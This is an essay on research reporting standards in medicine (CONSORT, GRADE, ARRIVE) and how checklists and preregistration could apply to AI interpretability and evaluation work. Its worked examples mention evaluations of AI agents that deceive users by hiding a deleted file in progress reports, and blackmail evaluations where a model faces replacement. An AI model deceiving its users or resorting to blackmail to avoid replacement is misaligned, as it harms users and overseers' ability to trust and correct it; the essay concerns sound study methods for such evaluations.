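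CONSORT is a checklist of what researchers should report about a trial, not how they should run it. If everyone in a trial knew who was getting the drug, the researchers can satisfy the item on blinding by saying so. Hopewell and colleagues therefore warn against using the checklist to score a trial's quality. They explain its purpose by quoting the statistician Douglas Altman, who wrote that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done".

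### What the items are for

Many of the items deal with choices that AI researchers also make. The right-hand column below gives a rough equivalent for each.

| CONSORT item | Reason for it | Equivalent in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, including the exact measure and time point | Authors could otherwise report only the outcomes that came out well | The metric for a circuit, or the definition of blackmail |
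| Changes after the trial began | A change made after seeing results is more likely to bias them | A new metric or prompt after the first runs |
| Who could take part | Readers need to know which patients the result applies to | Which models and inputs the team chose |
| Interim analyses and reasons for stopping | A team that stops at a good moment may catch a random extreme | Sampling replies until the behaviour appears |
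| Who knew which treatment each patient received | Expectations can affect how people assess outcomes | Whether graders knew which model wrote a reply |
| Any correction for multiple tests, or the lack of one | More tests produce more false positives | The number of layers, heads or features tested |
| Planned and unplanned analyses, labelled as such | Findings from unplanned subgroups seldom hold up | Explanations that the team thought of after seeing the data |

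Some of the clearest evidence supports the item on changes. Hopewell and colleagues cite a comparison of 102 trials with their original protocols. In 62%, the published report had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome, the main result the trial set out to measure. The figure was 40% in a second group of 48 trials. None of the 150 reports mentioned any such change.

They also cite a review of 143 trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work. The typical trial had recorded only 66 events, such as deaths or heart attacks, and its treatment appeared to cut their risk by about half. Effects that large are often overestimates when a trial stops on so little data. Yet 48 of the reports did not state whether the team had followed a stopping rule, and 28 did not give the planned sample size.

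### The participant flow diagram

CONSORT's diagram shows how many people remained at each stage of a trial. It starts with how many people the researchers assessed for entry and how many they randomised. For each treatment group, it then shows how many received the treatment, completed the follow-up and entered the final analysis. Authors also give the reasons for losses and exclusions.

The number of people assessed helps readers judge whether the participants resemble patients in general, although trial teams often don't have it. The later counts show whether the two groups were still comparable at the end. Randomisation makes the groups alike apart from chance differences, but people who leave a trial are unlikely to be typical of those who joined.

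Suppose a trial gives 100 people a drug and 100 a placebo, and 50 in each group recover. The drug has no effect. But 20 people in the drug group get worse and drop out, and the researchers analyse only those who finished. The recovery rate is then 62.5% (50 of 80) for the drug and 50% for the placebo. The diagram would show that the researchers randomised 100 people to the drug but analysed only 80. The usual safeguard is an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group they were assigned to.

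AI researchers drop prompts, models, failed runs and replies that they cannot grade. These losses can distort a study's result, just as losing patients can distort the result of a clinical trial.

### Rating the evidence is a separate task

A complete report lets readers judge a study, but someone still has to assess the evidence, often from many studies at once. Medicine uses a second system for this, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). CONSORT applies to the report of one trial, whereas GRADE rates the certainty of a body of evidence about a particular outcome.

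The first step is to define the question. *Core GRADE 1*, which introduces a shortened version of the system, does this by specifying the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. Evidence from randomised trials then starts as "high" certainty and evidence from non-randomised studies as "low", as *Core GRADE 4* (2025) explains. Raters can lower the starting level for five reasons, which *Accuracy of epilepsy screening tools in community and primary care settings*, a plan for a medical review, defines:

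- risk of bias: flaws in how researchers designed, ran or analysed the studies
- imprecision: too little data to pin down the effect
- inconsistency: studies that disagree with one another
- indirectness: patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question
- publication bias: missing studies, usually ones with negative results

Raters can also raise the level if well-conducted non-randomised studies find a large effect. The final certainty rating is high, moderate, low or very low, and it determines how reviewers word their conclusions. According to *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, reviewers say a treatment "reduces" a risk if certainty is high, "probably reduces" it if moderate, and "may reduce" it if low. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) say that guideline panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty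 is high or moderate.

A paper could therefore follow CONSORT perfectly and still provide weak evidence. So could a fully reported blackmail evaluation, because an invented scenario is indirect evidence of how AI agents behave in real offices.

GRADE would be hard to copy in AI research because it depends on agreement that randomised trials are the best starting point. Lan and colleagues say that interpretability researchers have not yet agreed on what good practice is. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims about mechanisms, which is closer in purpose to GRADE than to CONSORT. A reporting guideline is easier to start with because researchers can agree to disclose a choice without agreeing on which choice is best.

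### Two proposals for interpretability

The null-model test is one part of a longer list of recommendations in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to begin by stating the target of an explanation. That means specifying the behaviour and inputs, the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. The error of an explanation e is then its average error over those questions:

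L(e) = average over questions q of D(the model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

D measures how far apart the two answers are. For a circuit, the question might be what the model outputs on a given sentence, and the circuit's answer is the model's output when everything outside the circuit is knocked out. Researchers should report the remaining error of the explanation they chose. If even the best explanation of the permitted kind has a large error, they were probably looking for the wrong kind of explanation.

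Authors should also say whether other explanations fit equally well and, if so, report all of them instead of picking one. Asking fewer questions can't solve this problem, because it rules out fewer explanations. Finally, authors should measure uncertainty, for example by repeating the analysis with different random seeds or data. They should also compare the result with null models and state the scope of the claim, such as whether it is descriptive or causal.

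A team can still choose questions and an error measure that favour its preferred explanation. Méloux and colleagues accept this and ask only that the team disclose these choices to readers. They say that most of these steps need little extra computation, because researchers can reuse activations they have already recorded and can make some null models without retraining. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

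Lan and colleagues start from known mistakes and pair each with a check. Against cherry-picked examples, researchers should test on random samples or the full data and report the cases that fail. Against explanations that work only on familiar inputs, they should try new kinds of input. Other checks apply to one method:

- Probing: follow up with an intervention on the model.
- Activation patching: use several sets of prompts and record how much the result varies.
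- Sparse autoencoders: check how often a feature misses the concept it supposedly represents.
- Steering (changing activations to alter a model's output): test on varied benchmarks.

These are mostly instructions for running experiments, so they go beyond what CONSORT does. That makes them riskier to enforce in a young field, where a check that is standard now may turn out to be flawed. Lan and colleagues recognise this risk and want guidelines to set only minimum requirements, to change as methods improve, and never to serve as proof that a study is correct. A reporting guideline could include the same checks by asking authors whether they ran each one and what they found.

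In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) add that a claim should be falsifiable. In a paper, this would mean stating what result would have counted against the explanation.

### A code for alignment research

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a broader code called ECAISA, covering both interpretability and evaluations. It has eight principles:

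1. Release code, data and methods, or explain what is missing.
2. Report failures and null results, along with funding and conflicts of interest.
3. Match the strength of each claim to the evidence.
4. Have outsiders verify important claims.
5. Keep data and code in a lasting, citable form.
6. Invite people to try to break the result.
7. Keep a list of known uncertainties.
8. Separate fact from speculation.

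A reviewer gives a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle, depending on whether the practice is absent, partial or complete. Only evidence in the paper and its linked materials counts, and the reviewer gives the lower score when in doubt. The eighth principle needs work because it has two definitions, and a paper could do well on one while ignoring the other. It is "epistemic hygiene" in Navaie's list of principles, which describes habits such as labelling conjecture, but "decision relevance" in the scoring guide, which covers how people should use the result when making decisions.

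The code's requirements increase with the consequences of a paper's claims. Early conceptual work need only label its conjectures, list its uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Empirical papers that guide further research need a preregistration or analysis plan, full results and a replication package. If a paper claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures, it also needs independent replication or adversarial testing. The full code applies when people use a claim to justify releasing a model or to set policy.

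Navaie also addresses the risk that publishing an attack or a dangerous prompt will help someone misuse it, which is a greater problem in AI safety than in most medical research. Navaie would let authors remove sensitive details, share them only with approved outsiders, or delay releasing them, as long as they publicly record what they withheld and why. Navaie compares this with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects without revealing how they make the drug.

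### What ten papers can show

Navaie checked ten current alignment papers for five practices. Four were about training models on human feedback, three about red-teaming or safety evaluation, two about interpretability and one about robustness.

| Practice | Papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
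| Cites independent verification of the main claim | 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% |
| Discusses limitations or remaining risk | 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |

Navaie argues that the result for independent verification is enough to show that the practice "cannot be common". That is too strong. When none of n papers has a feature, the upper end of the interval is

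z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96,

which gives 3.84/13.84, or 27.8%, for ten papers. If one alignment paper in five had independent verification, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 11% of the time (0.8^10). The interval also assumes random sampling and correct coding. Only one person coded the papers, and that person was Navaie, who had designed the code.

The measure also makes a low score likely. It counts a paper only if the paper cites a replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its own main claim. Other teams usually replicate a finding after its publication, so the original paper can't mention their work. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often anyone later checks alignment research. It is just as easy to read too much into the high score for limitations, since a paper needed only to discuss them substantively. Navaie is now extending the study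 to at least 30 papers with two coders. If none of 30 papers cited independent verification, the upper limit would fall to about 11%.

Navaie separately scored eight well-known papers with the full 0–2 scale. A second person scored three of them and gave the same score in 20 of 24 cases, which suggests that others can use the scale, although three papers is a small test. All eight papers scored zero for full reporting and for uncertainty accounting. The published averages don't support Navaie's description of independent verification as near zero in every group. The papers on interpretability and robustness each scored 1 out of 2 for verification, and the average for all eight was about 0.6.

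### Evaluation Cards

Evaluation results also appear on leaderboards, company blogs and the "model cards" that developers publish with new models. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combine these results into one public database with a standard format. They extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice and sorted them into five stages: design, preparation, running the test, later maintenance, and publication.

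For each result, the database shows whether anyone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether that score can be compared with others. It also records which test the score comes from. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced section of a version called MATH-500.

The database covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. The team grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, was missing from 93.9%. Where developers and outsiders had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers supplied none. Some settings may appear in papers or appendices that the database did not capture,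 so actual reporting could be somewhat better.

Missing settings matter because different organisations often report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one organisation. Of the 181 sets of results that could be compared across organisations, 52% differed by more than the 5% threshold Reuel and colleagues used. They did not adjust for sampling error, so chance may explain some of the differences, but readers can't tell which ones without the settings.

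Evaluation Cards uses software to collect what authors have already published, so they do not have to fill in another form. This makes it easier to adopt but leaves out anything that happened before publication. Pilot runs and decisions made during testing are seldom recorded publicly, so Reuel and colleagues leave them to preregistration. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026.

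### What the proposals have in common

| Item | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Lan and colleagues | Navaie | Reuel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose or scope of the claim | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Settings, data and code | Partly | – | Yes | Yes |
| Null models or other baselines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertainty or variation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Failures and negative results | – | Yes | Yes | – |
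| Other explanations that fit | Yes | – | Partly | – |
| Plans made in advance | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Who checked or reported the result | – | – | Yes | Yes |

A dash means the item is not among the proposal's main requirements. All four proposals include some form of baseline, but they place less emphasis on how many things a team tried and dropped. Navaie comes closest by requiring authors to report failures. CONSORT's flow diagram is a more exact model because it requires a count at each stage and a reason for each loss.

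The following draft checklist is a synthesis of CONSORT and these four proposals. No organisation has adopted or tested it.

1. **Claim.** State exactly what the study claims, which models and inputs it covers, and what result would have counted against it.
2. **Plan.** Say which hypotheses and analyses came before the results, link to any dated record, and explain later changes.
3. **Materials.** Give the model version, prompts, settings, data and code. List anything withheld and the reason.
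4. **Measurement.** Define the outcome, and say who or what scored it and how reliable the scoring was.
5. **Flow.** Give the number of prompts, models, settings and methods tried, the number kept, and the reason for dropping the rest. Do the same for individual runs and replies.
6. **Baseline.** Describe the null model or control. Say whether the team repeated the whole procedure on it, including any search.
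7. **Result.** Report the size of the effect, the error that remains, and how much both vary across seeds, prompts or other reasonable choices.
8. **Failures.** Report negative results and the cases that the explanation does not cover.
9. **Alternatives.** List the other explanations tested and those that still fit.
10. **Independence.** Name any outside checks, funding and conflicts of interest, and any access to models or data that outsiders lack.

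As with CONSORT, "not done" would be an acceptable answer to any item. Extensions could add questions for particular methods, such as questions about the six choices Miller and colleagues identified for circuits.

### The checklist applied to a circuit

For their "Mary and John" circuit, Wang and colleagues already disclosed much of what the checklist requires, including the exact claim, the measure, the remaining error and their surprise at finding the backup heads.

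The flow item would require the authors to state how many sentence patterns, models and measures of success they tried before settling on those in the paper. They would also say whether they used the same sentences to find the heads and to test the finished circuit. They have already explained why they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, but the checklist would also require the circuit's score under both methods, so that readers could see how much the choice mattered.

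For the baseline, the authors could compare the circuit with random circuits from the same model, as Shi and colleagues later did. They would write "not done" for repeating their search in networks with random weights, so readers would know this comparison is missing.

The item on alternatives would change the paper most. Shi and colleagues pruned the circuit and showed that at least one smaller circuit fits almost equally well. Under the rule in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the paper would present the 26 heads as one of a set of circuits that fit. It would also limit its claim to one model and one type of sentence.

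### The checklist applied to a deception evaluation

Suppose a team tests whether AI agents hide their mistakes. In each scenario, an agent accidentally deletes a file and then has to write a progress report for its user. The team counts a report as deceptive if it says or implies that the file is safe. The paper's headline is that models deceived their users 30% of the time. All the numbers here are invented, but the checklist would require a table like this one:

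| Stage | Tried | Kept | Reason for dropping the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts (ten scenarios, four wordings each) | 40 | 2 | No deception in 20 pilot replies per prompt |
| Models | 7 | 5 | Two refused to play the role |
| Temperature settings | 3 | 1 | One gave garbled text, one gave near-identical replies |
| Replies (5 models × 2 prompts × 100) | 1,000 | 800 | 60 timed out, 90 were refusals, 50 divided the graders |

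The 30% comes from 240 deceptive reports among the 800 replies the team kept. The rate would be 27% (240 of 890) if the team counted refusals as honest, and 24% as a share of all 1,000 attempts. Each figure is defensible, but a reader needs the table to see how they differ.

The discarded prompts matter much more. If the other 38 never produce deception, the average rate across all 40 prompts is 1.5%. The team may search for prompts that work if it claims only that these models can deceive their users, because one clear example is enough to show that, but it cannot use the 30% to estimate how often they do so. The team would therefore have to state in the paper which claim it is making, list all 40 prompts, and identify the two it used.

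The team would also need a control, which could be the same scenarios run without deleting the file, so that a report saying the file is safe would be true. If the graders still marked 5% of these reports as deceptive, some of the deception counted in the main test would probably be grading error too. If another language model did the grading, the paper would name it, give its instructions, and report how often its grades matched those of people who did not know which model had written each reply.

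Finally, the authors would give the exact version of each model and the dates of the tests, since a developer can change a model without changing its name. If they worked for one of the developers, they would say so and disclose any access outsiders lack, such as access to an unreleased model. They might have good reason to withhold a prompt that reliably makes an agent lie, but they would still have to include it in the count.

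## Have reporting guidelines made research more reliable?

A guideline can improve papers without improving the research in them. Suppose a team tests a drug on mice, and the person who measures the tumours knows which mice received it. A checklist that prompts the team to disclose this makes the paper more complete. It can also improve the study's design if the team sees it early enough to have the tumours measured by someone who doesn't know. Most research on guidelines has measured only how completely papers report what the researchers did, which doesn't show whether fewer of the findings are false.

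### The trial at PLOS ONE

ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments), a guideline for reporting animal studies, was published in 2010. Many journals endorsed it, but reporting had not improved much when *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested an ARRIVE checklist that authors fill in themselves.

Between March and June 2015, the team randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE. For 845 of them, the journal told authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist and give the page where the manuscript covered each item. The journal handled the other 844 as usual. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial. If authors ignored the request, the journal asked once more and then let the manuscript proceed either way. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

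The journal accepted 672 of the papers, 332 from the checklist group and 340 from the control group. The researchers removed any mention of the checklist from the papers. Two trained assessors then scored each paper independently, and a third settled disagreements. The main outcome was the share of papers that met all 38 parts of the guideline.

No paper in either group met every relevant part of the checklist. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant parts in the checklist group and 36.8% in the control group. Only one part improved significantly. In the checklist group, 74.1% of papers adequately described the animals' living conditions, such as food, temperature and light, compared with 52.1% in the control group. Those details help other laboratories repeat an experiment, but safeguards against bias matter more for judging the result.

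| What the paper reported | Usual handling | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Whether the people assessing outcomes knew the groups | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| A calculation of how many animals the study needed | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Which animals the researchers excluded | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| All four | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The apparently large rise for random assignment comes from an exploratory analysis without a significance test. The trial could also have missed modest improvements, because it had only enough papers to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a single part of the guideline, after correcting for the number of tests. The checklist group scored higher on 29 of the 38 parts, usually by only a few percentage points, so the checklist may have had a small effect. Hair and colleagues judged that the benefit would have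 to be much larger to justify the extra work. Asking for the checklist also lengthened the median time in the editorial office from six days to nine.

The team's main explanation is that nobody checked the answers. Leaving out the 31 papers whose authors ignored the request made little difference, so those papers do not account for the result. The team also suggests that ARRIVE has too many items and that some are unclear. Assessors agreed closely on whether a title named the species, but no better than chance on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for a statistical test (for example, a single animal or a whole litter). Asking at submission may also be too late, since the experiments are over by then.

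### Journals that endorse CONSORT

The evidence on CONSORT is more favourable but less rigorous. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than other journals on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, and five of the differences were significant at the 1% level. For example, trial reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to explain adequately how researchers hid upcoming treatment assignments from the staff enrolling patients.

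None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, so the difference could arise because journals that endorse CONSORT have stricter editors or attract more careful authors. Endorsement could mean as little as recommending CONSORT in the instructions to authors, and Turner and colleagues could not determine which journals enforced it. Three of the five authors disclosed that they had led the development of CONSORT.

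Later studies found weaker evidence that journal endorsement of guidelines improves reporting. *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry* compared abstracts from before and after CONSORT issued guidance for them. The average score rose from 38.4% to 45.4%, but the later abstracts scored almost the same in journals that endorsed the guidance (45.9%) as in those that did not (45.4%). The guidance may have influenced authors everywhere, or reporting may have been improving anyway. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* reports that a review of nine other guidelines was inconclusive. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* examined a sample of papers on animal welfare, pain relief and anaesthesia, and found no significant difference in reporting in 2015 between journals that supported the ARRIVE guideline and journals that did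 not.

### The Nature journals' checklist

In May 2013, the Nature journals began requiring authors in the life sciences to complete a checklist while revising their papers. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared articles from before and after the change, along with articles on similar topics from other publishers. The main outcome was whether animal studies addressed four safeguards: random assignment, blinding, sample size and exclusions.

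Before the change, none of 203 Nature articles addressed all four. Afterwards, 31 of 189 (16.4%) did. In the other journals, only one article did in each period. The improvement was much larger than at PLOS ONE, but 16.4% was still far below the researchers' original target of 80%.

Much of it came from authors admitting what they had not done, which counted as compliance, as it does under CONSORT.

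| Nature articles on animal research | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reported blinding | 4% | 23% |
| Said there was no blinding | 2% | 40% |
| Reported a sample size calculation | 2% | 15% |
| Said there was no such calculation | 2% | 49% |

These admissions let readers discount a result when, for example, nobody was blinded, but they do not improve the experiment. The rise in reported blinding from 4% to 23% overstates the improvement in design, because some earlier teams probably blinded their assessors without saying so. Authors also received the checklist after submitting the paper, when most of the experiments were finished.

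Because the study was not randomised, the checklist may not explain all of the improvement. Editors and reviewers probably paid more attention to reporting at the same time. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* shows why a comparison group matters. It compared *Nature* with *Cell* and found that reporting of the animals' sex improved over time when the journals were combined, but not significantly in either one, so the researchers doubted that the checklist alone explained the rise.

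The Nature study was done without access to the checklists that authors had completed, so it could not show whether authors had filled them in wrongly or editors had accepted papers with known gaps. It cites earlier work by Blanco and colleagues in which the submitted CONSORT checklist matched the published paper for only one of six studies.

### Does checking make the difference?

The Nature journals' editors worked with authors on the checklist, while PLOS ONE's staff only requested it. The journals also differed in many other ways, so a small trial at the medical journal *BMJ Open* provides better evidence. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) randomised 24 manuscripts to receive an extra editorial check or not. Authors in both groups had submitted a completed CONSORT checklist.

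A doctoral student who knew CONSORT well checked 12 manuscripts for eight important items. He then wrote to the authors through the editor, listing what was missing and giving examples of good reporting. After revision, these papers adequately reported 7.0 of the eight items on average, compared with 5.7 in the control group. The difference, adjusted for the papers' initial quality, was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58).

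The journal rejected three papers in each group, so the team had to estimate their final scores. The difference rose to 1.75 items when the team counted only the 18 revised papers, and fell to almost nothing under the least favourable assumption about the rejected ones. That assumption is unlikely, since it means that every rejected control paper would have become perfect and none in the other group would have improved. Still, the study involved only one expert at one journal.

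Other trials tried cheaper approaches:

- **A customised checklist.** Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, gave authors at 46 journals a checklist tailored to their trial when they revised their papers. Almost a quarter of the authors chose the wrong CONSORT extension or missed one they needed.
- **Reminders to peer reviewers.** Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, ran two trials in which journals emailed reviewers a list of ten items to check. One covered trial results and the other covered trial protocols.
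- **A writing template.** Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, gave authors a document with the guideline's items built in before they wrote the paper. Only 37 of 130 participants sent back a manuscript.

| Trial | Who had to act | Items reported with the intervention | Items reported without it |
|---|---|---|---|
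| Hopewell and colleagues | Authors | 51% | 47% |
| Speich and colleagues, trial results | Peer reviewers | 69.3% | 66.6% |
| Speich and colleagues, protocols | Peer reviewers | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Struthers and colleagues | Authors | 57% | 50% |
| Blanco and colleagues | A CONSORT expert | 88% | 71% |

The trials assessed different items, so you can compare only the two figures within each row. Only Blanco and colleagues found a statistically clear difference. The template trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit, since its interval ran from 5 percentage points worse to 18 points better.

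The most likely explanation for the trials' different results is whether someone checked the manuscripts for missing items. In the *BMJ Open* trial, unlike the others, one person was responsible for finding the gaps and told the authors exactly what to add. The reminders to peer reviewers covered only ten items, and the customised checklist arrived at the revision stage, so neither a shorter list nor asking at revision is enough. An earlier trial also supports this explanation. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) found a benefit from adding a statistical reviewer, while Blanco and colleagues report that suggesting checklists to the ordinary reviewers had no positive effect.

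Checking takes time, however. The expert at *BMJ Open* spent an average of 87 minutes on each manuscript. At the time of the ARRIVE trial, PLOS ONE published about 5,000 articles a year on live animals. At that rate, checking eight items in each would have taken about 7,250 hours a year, or roughly four full-time staff, not counting rejected papers. Less senior reviewers could do some of this work. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained early-career researchers using a CONSORT-based tool detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process. The study did not measure whether authors then corrected their reporting.

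### Are the studies better designed, and are fewer findings false?

Evidence about trial design comes mainly from long-term trends. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* covers trials published between 1966 and 2018. The share at risk of bias because researchers might not have assigned patients at random fell from 54.0% in 1990–1995 to 36.4% in 2010–2018. Over the same period, the share at risk because staff might have known the next patient's treatment in advance fell from 62.8% to 50.9%. But the share at risk from patients and staff knowing who received which treatment has risen since 2000, to 56.9%.

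CONSORT appeared in 1996, so it could have contributed to the improvements, but so could better training, stricter funders and other reforms. Such ratings also depend on what the papers report. If a team had always used a proper random sequence but only began describing it after CONSORT, its trials would be rated as having a lower risk of bias even though its methods hadn't changed. This probably explains part of the trend. *The effect of the CONSORT statement on the amount of “unclear” Risk* found that reviewers became slightly less likely over time to rate a trial's risk of bias as "unclear", which they do when a paper lacks the necessary information.

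None of these studies measured whether fewer findings were false. The usual argument for expecting an improvement relies on indirect evidence. Animal studies that do not report safeguards such as random assignment tend to find larger effects, which suggests that their estimates are inflated. But if the missing safeguard causes the inflation, reporting its absence does not correct the estimate. It helps only if readers respond by giving the estimate less weight.

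A direct test would randomly assign manuscripts either to normal handling or to a check against a reporting guideline, then try to replicate the published findings from both groups. It would be expensive, and it could show an improvement only if the guideline changed which papers the journal accepted or what they claimed. Testing whether the guideline affects study design would require giving it to researchers before they start their experiments.

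### Checklists at machine learning conferences

Machine learning conferences adopted checklists quickly, but the evidence for them is weaker than in medicine. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a reproducibility checklist for its 2019 meeting. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2020) reports that 34% of reviewers found the answers useful for judging a paper. For many questions, papers with a "yes" answer were more likely to be accepted. However, this association disappeared among papers whose reviewers found the checklist useful, where one would expect it to be strongest if reviewers were rewarding good reporting.

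Magnusson and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, found a similar association in 10,405 submissions to conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Some authors gave the same answer to every question, which the team suspected was a way to avoid filling in a compulsory form. Their papers were less likely to be accepted, which suggests that reviewers judged the papers themselves rather than counting "yes" answers. Neither study can show whether a checklist changes papers, because neither compared similar submissions with and without one.

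More recent evidence shows that some authors complete the forms carelessly. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed the public checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, a major NLP conference. Authors who answer "no" to a question that applies to their paper are supposed to explain why. In the main part of the conference, about 45% of these explanations were blank or no longer than ten words.

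That figure overstates the problem, because ten words can be a perfectly good explanation. Only about 10% were blank. The contradictions are harder to excuse. In 281 of the 1,809 main-conference papers (15.5%), authors answered "no" to a general question and then "yes" to a question that depended on it. For example, they said that they had not used or created any data or software, and then that they had documented it. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of 6% without explaining the difference.)

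A "yes" can also mislead. Authors must cite a section of the paper to support it, but Jinnath and Zhao found that some of the cited sections did not answer the question. For example, some authors who claimed to have discussed the risks of their work cited a "Limitations" section that covered only technical details. The study did not measure how often a "yes" was false across all the papers.

NeurIPS has since made its checklist harder to skip. Under the instructions reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), the conference will reject without review any paper that lacks one. It also asks reviewers to consider the answers and publishes the final checklist with the paper. The rules do not make anyone responsible for verifying the answers.

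Software could reduce the work of verification. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes an experiment at NeurIPS in which a language model checked authors' answers against their papers for discrepancies and suggested improvements. The advice went to the authors, who could use it before submission. A conference could run the same comparison itself and send the authors specific requests, as the expert did at *BMJ Open*.

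### What this means for a checklist that authors fill in themselves

Simply adding the ten-item draft checklist for interpretability and evaluation papers to a conference's submission form would probably change little. The *BMJ Open* trial suggests assigning someone to check a few important items and send the authors specific requests. In this field, the items could be how many prompts, models and methods the team tried, what baseline it used, and how it measured the outcome.

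The form should ask for facts rather than a "yes", so that a checker can compare an answer such as "We tried 40 prompts and kept 2" with the paper's methods and results. The questions also need to be precise enough for two readers to agree on whether a paper has answered them, and the organisers could test this on a few dozen papers first. "Not done" should remain an acceptable answer, since much of the gain at the Nature journals came from authors who said what they had left out.

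Even a careful checker sees only what the authors submit. If the team in the deception example left its 38 discarded prompts out of both the paper and the form, the two would match. To detect the omission, the checker would need a record made before or during the experiments, such as a preregistration or a complete log of runs.

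## How would preregistration work for experiments on AI models?

A preregistration is most convincing when the data do not exist yet. A team that registers a drug trial before treating anyone cannot know how the patients will respond. AI researchers rarely have this protection. Once a developer releases a model, a team can run an experiment, see the result, and then register the experiment as a plan. The registration date therefore does not show that the team made its prediction before seeing the result.

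### Why cheap reruns make the problem worse

A psychologist could cheat in the same way, but testing 40 wordings on 100 participants each would take 4,000 people, whereas an AI researcher could finish in an afternoon. If no effect exists and each wording has a 5% chance of a false positive, testing all 40 will produce at least one false positive about 87% of the time.

Machine learning benchmarks also cost little to rerun, but Vaccaro points out that their fixed test sets and metrics leave researchers fewer choices. Experiments on AI agents cost little and can be designed in many ways. When Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one such experiment, the results ranged from a reversed effect to an unusually strong one.

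Some researchers think preregistration is unnecessary when experiments are cheap and quick. Horton and colleagues (2023), whom Vaccaro quotes, wrote that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". A related argument is that if the team publishes its code, anyone who doubts the result can rerun the experiment.

Rerunning the experiment would not expose the search for a prompt, however, and the published code shows only the one that worked. A psychologist's lucky result will probably disappear with new participants, but a prompt picked because it pushes a model towards a certain answer will probably do so again. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) warn in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that such a result can look reproducible for this reason.

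### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro proposes a form that researchers would complete before collecting data. The right-hand column below shows invented example entries for a blackmail evaluation.

| Field | What researchers register | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, access date, randomness settings, and limits on length and retries | Two named versions, temperature 1, no retries |
| Prompts | The full text, including system messages and examples | The whole scenario, word for word |
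| Pilot history | Prompts and models already tried, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis | "We tried 15 wordings on one model and kept the one that produced the most blackmail" |
| Exclusions | How to treat refused, malformed or filtered replies | A refusal counts as no blackmail |
| Judge model | Its version and instructions, and what to do if judges disagree or refuse | A named model grades each reply twice, and a person settles disagreements |
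| Confirmatory test | The main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule | Blackmail is more common when the model faces replacement, with p below 0.05 |
| Robustness checks | Every variation planned, all of which the team must report | Five further wordings |
| Sharing | Where to find the raw replies, data and code | A public archive |

A name like "GPT-4" can cover several models, so researchers give the exact version and the date they used it. For a model with downloadable weights, they identify the exact file and any compression. They also have to give prompts verbatim because small changes in wording or format can change the replies.

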